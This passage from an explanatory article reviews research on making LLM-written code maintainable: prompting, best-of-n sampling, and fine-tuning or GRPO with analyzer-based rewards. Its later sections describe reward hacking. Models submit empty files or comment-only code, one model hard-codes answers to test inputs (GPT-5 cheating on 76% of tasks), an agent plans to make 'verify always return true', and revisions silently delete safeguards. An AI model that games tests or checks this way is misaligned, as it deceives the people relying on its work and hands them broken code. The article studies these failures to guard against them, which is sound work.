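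The comparison is still a useful warning about earlier research, because many studies give their own method several model calls and the baseline only one. A developer who reads that a review agent cut code smells by a third should ask how much four ordinary attempts and a free analyzer would have cut them.

### Why prompts did better in SlopCodeBench

These results seem to contradict SlopCodeBench, where a one-page anti-slop prompt more than halved GPT 5.5's structural erosion. One reason for the difference is that every prompt in Kadam's main maintainability tests, including the one for the single attempt, already contained a requirement from the benchmark, for example about naming, length or the number of modules. The experiment therefore measured what a second, more general request adds to the first. SlopCodeBench's standard instructions didn't mention quality, so its anti-slop prompts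 had more room to help.

The prompts also differed in wording, as Kadam's instruction named the quality to improve, while the anti-slop prompt listed particular habits to avoid. Specific advice isn't essential, though. In CodePromptEval, an experiment described in Kadam's review, telling a model to act as someone who "follows best coding practices for maintainability" led to fewer Pylint findings and lower complexity, but slightly less correct code.

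The size of the programs probably matters most. A model writing one short function rarely has the chance to produce a 240-line `main`, but an agent that extends its own program eight times could add to the same function each time, and a prompt can steer it towards writing a new function instead of another branch. The choice of metric also matters, because splitting a large function lowers erosion but may hardly change the number of analyzer issues.

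At SlopCodeBench's prices, the standard GPT 5.5 agent costs $1.51 per checkpoint, and the anti-slop prompt adds $0.17. Running the standard agent four times and keeping the best result would cost about $6.04 per checkpoint, so the prompt might still be the better value even if sampling worked better.

Nobody seems to have compared the anti-slop prompt with running an agent several times and choosing the cleanest program. Kadam's own SlopCodeBench runs compare models, not techniques, and the DeepSWE results for techniques measure only whether the features work. A direct test would run the agent once with the anti-slop prompt, four times without it, and four times with it. The benefit of choosing the cleanest program might grow with each checkpoint, because the next one would start from better code.

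### Training with a quality signal

Training moves the cost to the beginning. Once a model has learned to write cleaner code, each later call costs the same as before. Kadam trained both Gemma models in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate solutions that pass the tests and have no analyzer findings.
- Preference training shows it pairs of working solutions and favours the one with fewer findings.
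- Reinforcement learning uses GRPO and rewards solutions that pass the tests and have no findings.

Reinforcement learning reduced maintainability issues the most. With best-of-four sampling, code from the two trained models had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than code from their untrained versions. Complexity didn't clearly change, and the judge preferred the trained version's code for only one of the two models.

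The effect on correctness depended on the model and the test. Compared with a single attempt before training, the HumanEval+ pass rate fell by 7.7 points for Gemma 4 31B and rose by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma, though that gain was within the margin of error. On the new contests, both models stayed within half a point of their original scores. On DeepSWE, the larger model's score fell from 15.5% to 13.7% and the smaller model's hardly changed; both changes were within the margin of error. The combined reward did not reduce correctness in general, but the loss on HumanEval+ is large enough to justify testing for it.

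Other researchers also add analyzers to the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines five signals: whether the answer contains extractable code, whether the code has valid syntax, how similar it is to a reference solution, what the analyzer Pylint reports, and how many tests it passes. When all the programs fail, test results alone would give the model nothing to learn from, but Pylint's report can still distinguish between them. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds the findings of another analyzer, Ruff, to a weighted sum of rewards.

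A weighted sum can have an unwanted effect on hard problems. Suppose 70% of the reward comes from tests and 30% from cleanliness, and a model makes four attempts at a problem it can't solve:

| Attempt | Test score | Cleanliness | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three serious attempts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 each | −0.58 each |
| Empty file | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | +1.73 |

An empty file has no faults for the analyzer to find, so it gets the highest reward in the group, and training pushes the model towards submitting empty files. A reward for similarity to a reference solution would counteract this. A simpler remedy is to count cleanliness only when the tests pass, so that all four failed attempts earn zero and none has an advantage. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such rewards, similarly recommends basing the reward on running the code and making any preference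 for quality depend on correctness where possible.

Kadam describes a 2025 project called REAL, which trained models to write code that was secure and maintainable as well as correct. Its researchers found that a model rewarded only for quality produced empty code or nothing but comments, so they added a reward for passing tests.

None of Kadam's three training methods penalizes length, and neither do test-only rewards. Some 2026 studies in Kadam's review address size more directly. ShortCoder trains models to write code that takes fewer tokens, and PAFT trains them to repair programs with minimal edits. A reward for small edits would target the scope creep in agents' bug fixes. Analyzers don't report this scope creep because unrequested code can be clean.

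### Satisfying the checker without improving the code

Requiring a program to pass its tests rules out the empty file, but a model can still cheat by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Such code can be short and free of findings but useless to anyone else. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect this cheating, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. In another case, an agent in training planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true".

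Models can easily get good analyzer scores even without being trained to. In one experiment, output that was effectively empty scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells. A tool called CORE has a model revise code until the analyzer CodeQL reports no more problems. In a user study of CORE, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

Automatic checks can also encourage the removal of code that a program needs. Kadam reports an experiment in which models repeatedly revised their own code, and 12.5% of the results had hidden deterioration. Requiring revisions to pass a static analyzer raised this to 20.8%, because the analyzer's rules missed protective checks that the model had deleted. An analyzer checks the current code for dangerous patterns and usually has no record of safeguards that were removed.

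Rewarding short code would make this problem worse. Leaving out error handling is an easy way to shorten a program, and the visible tests may never trigger the error. Anyone who pushes a model to write less therefore needs tests for the edge cases that a shorter program is most likely to drop. They also need to measure the result with a tool that wasn't used to produce it. Researchers measured an aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve in only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review.
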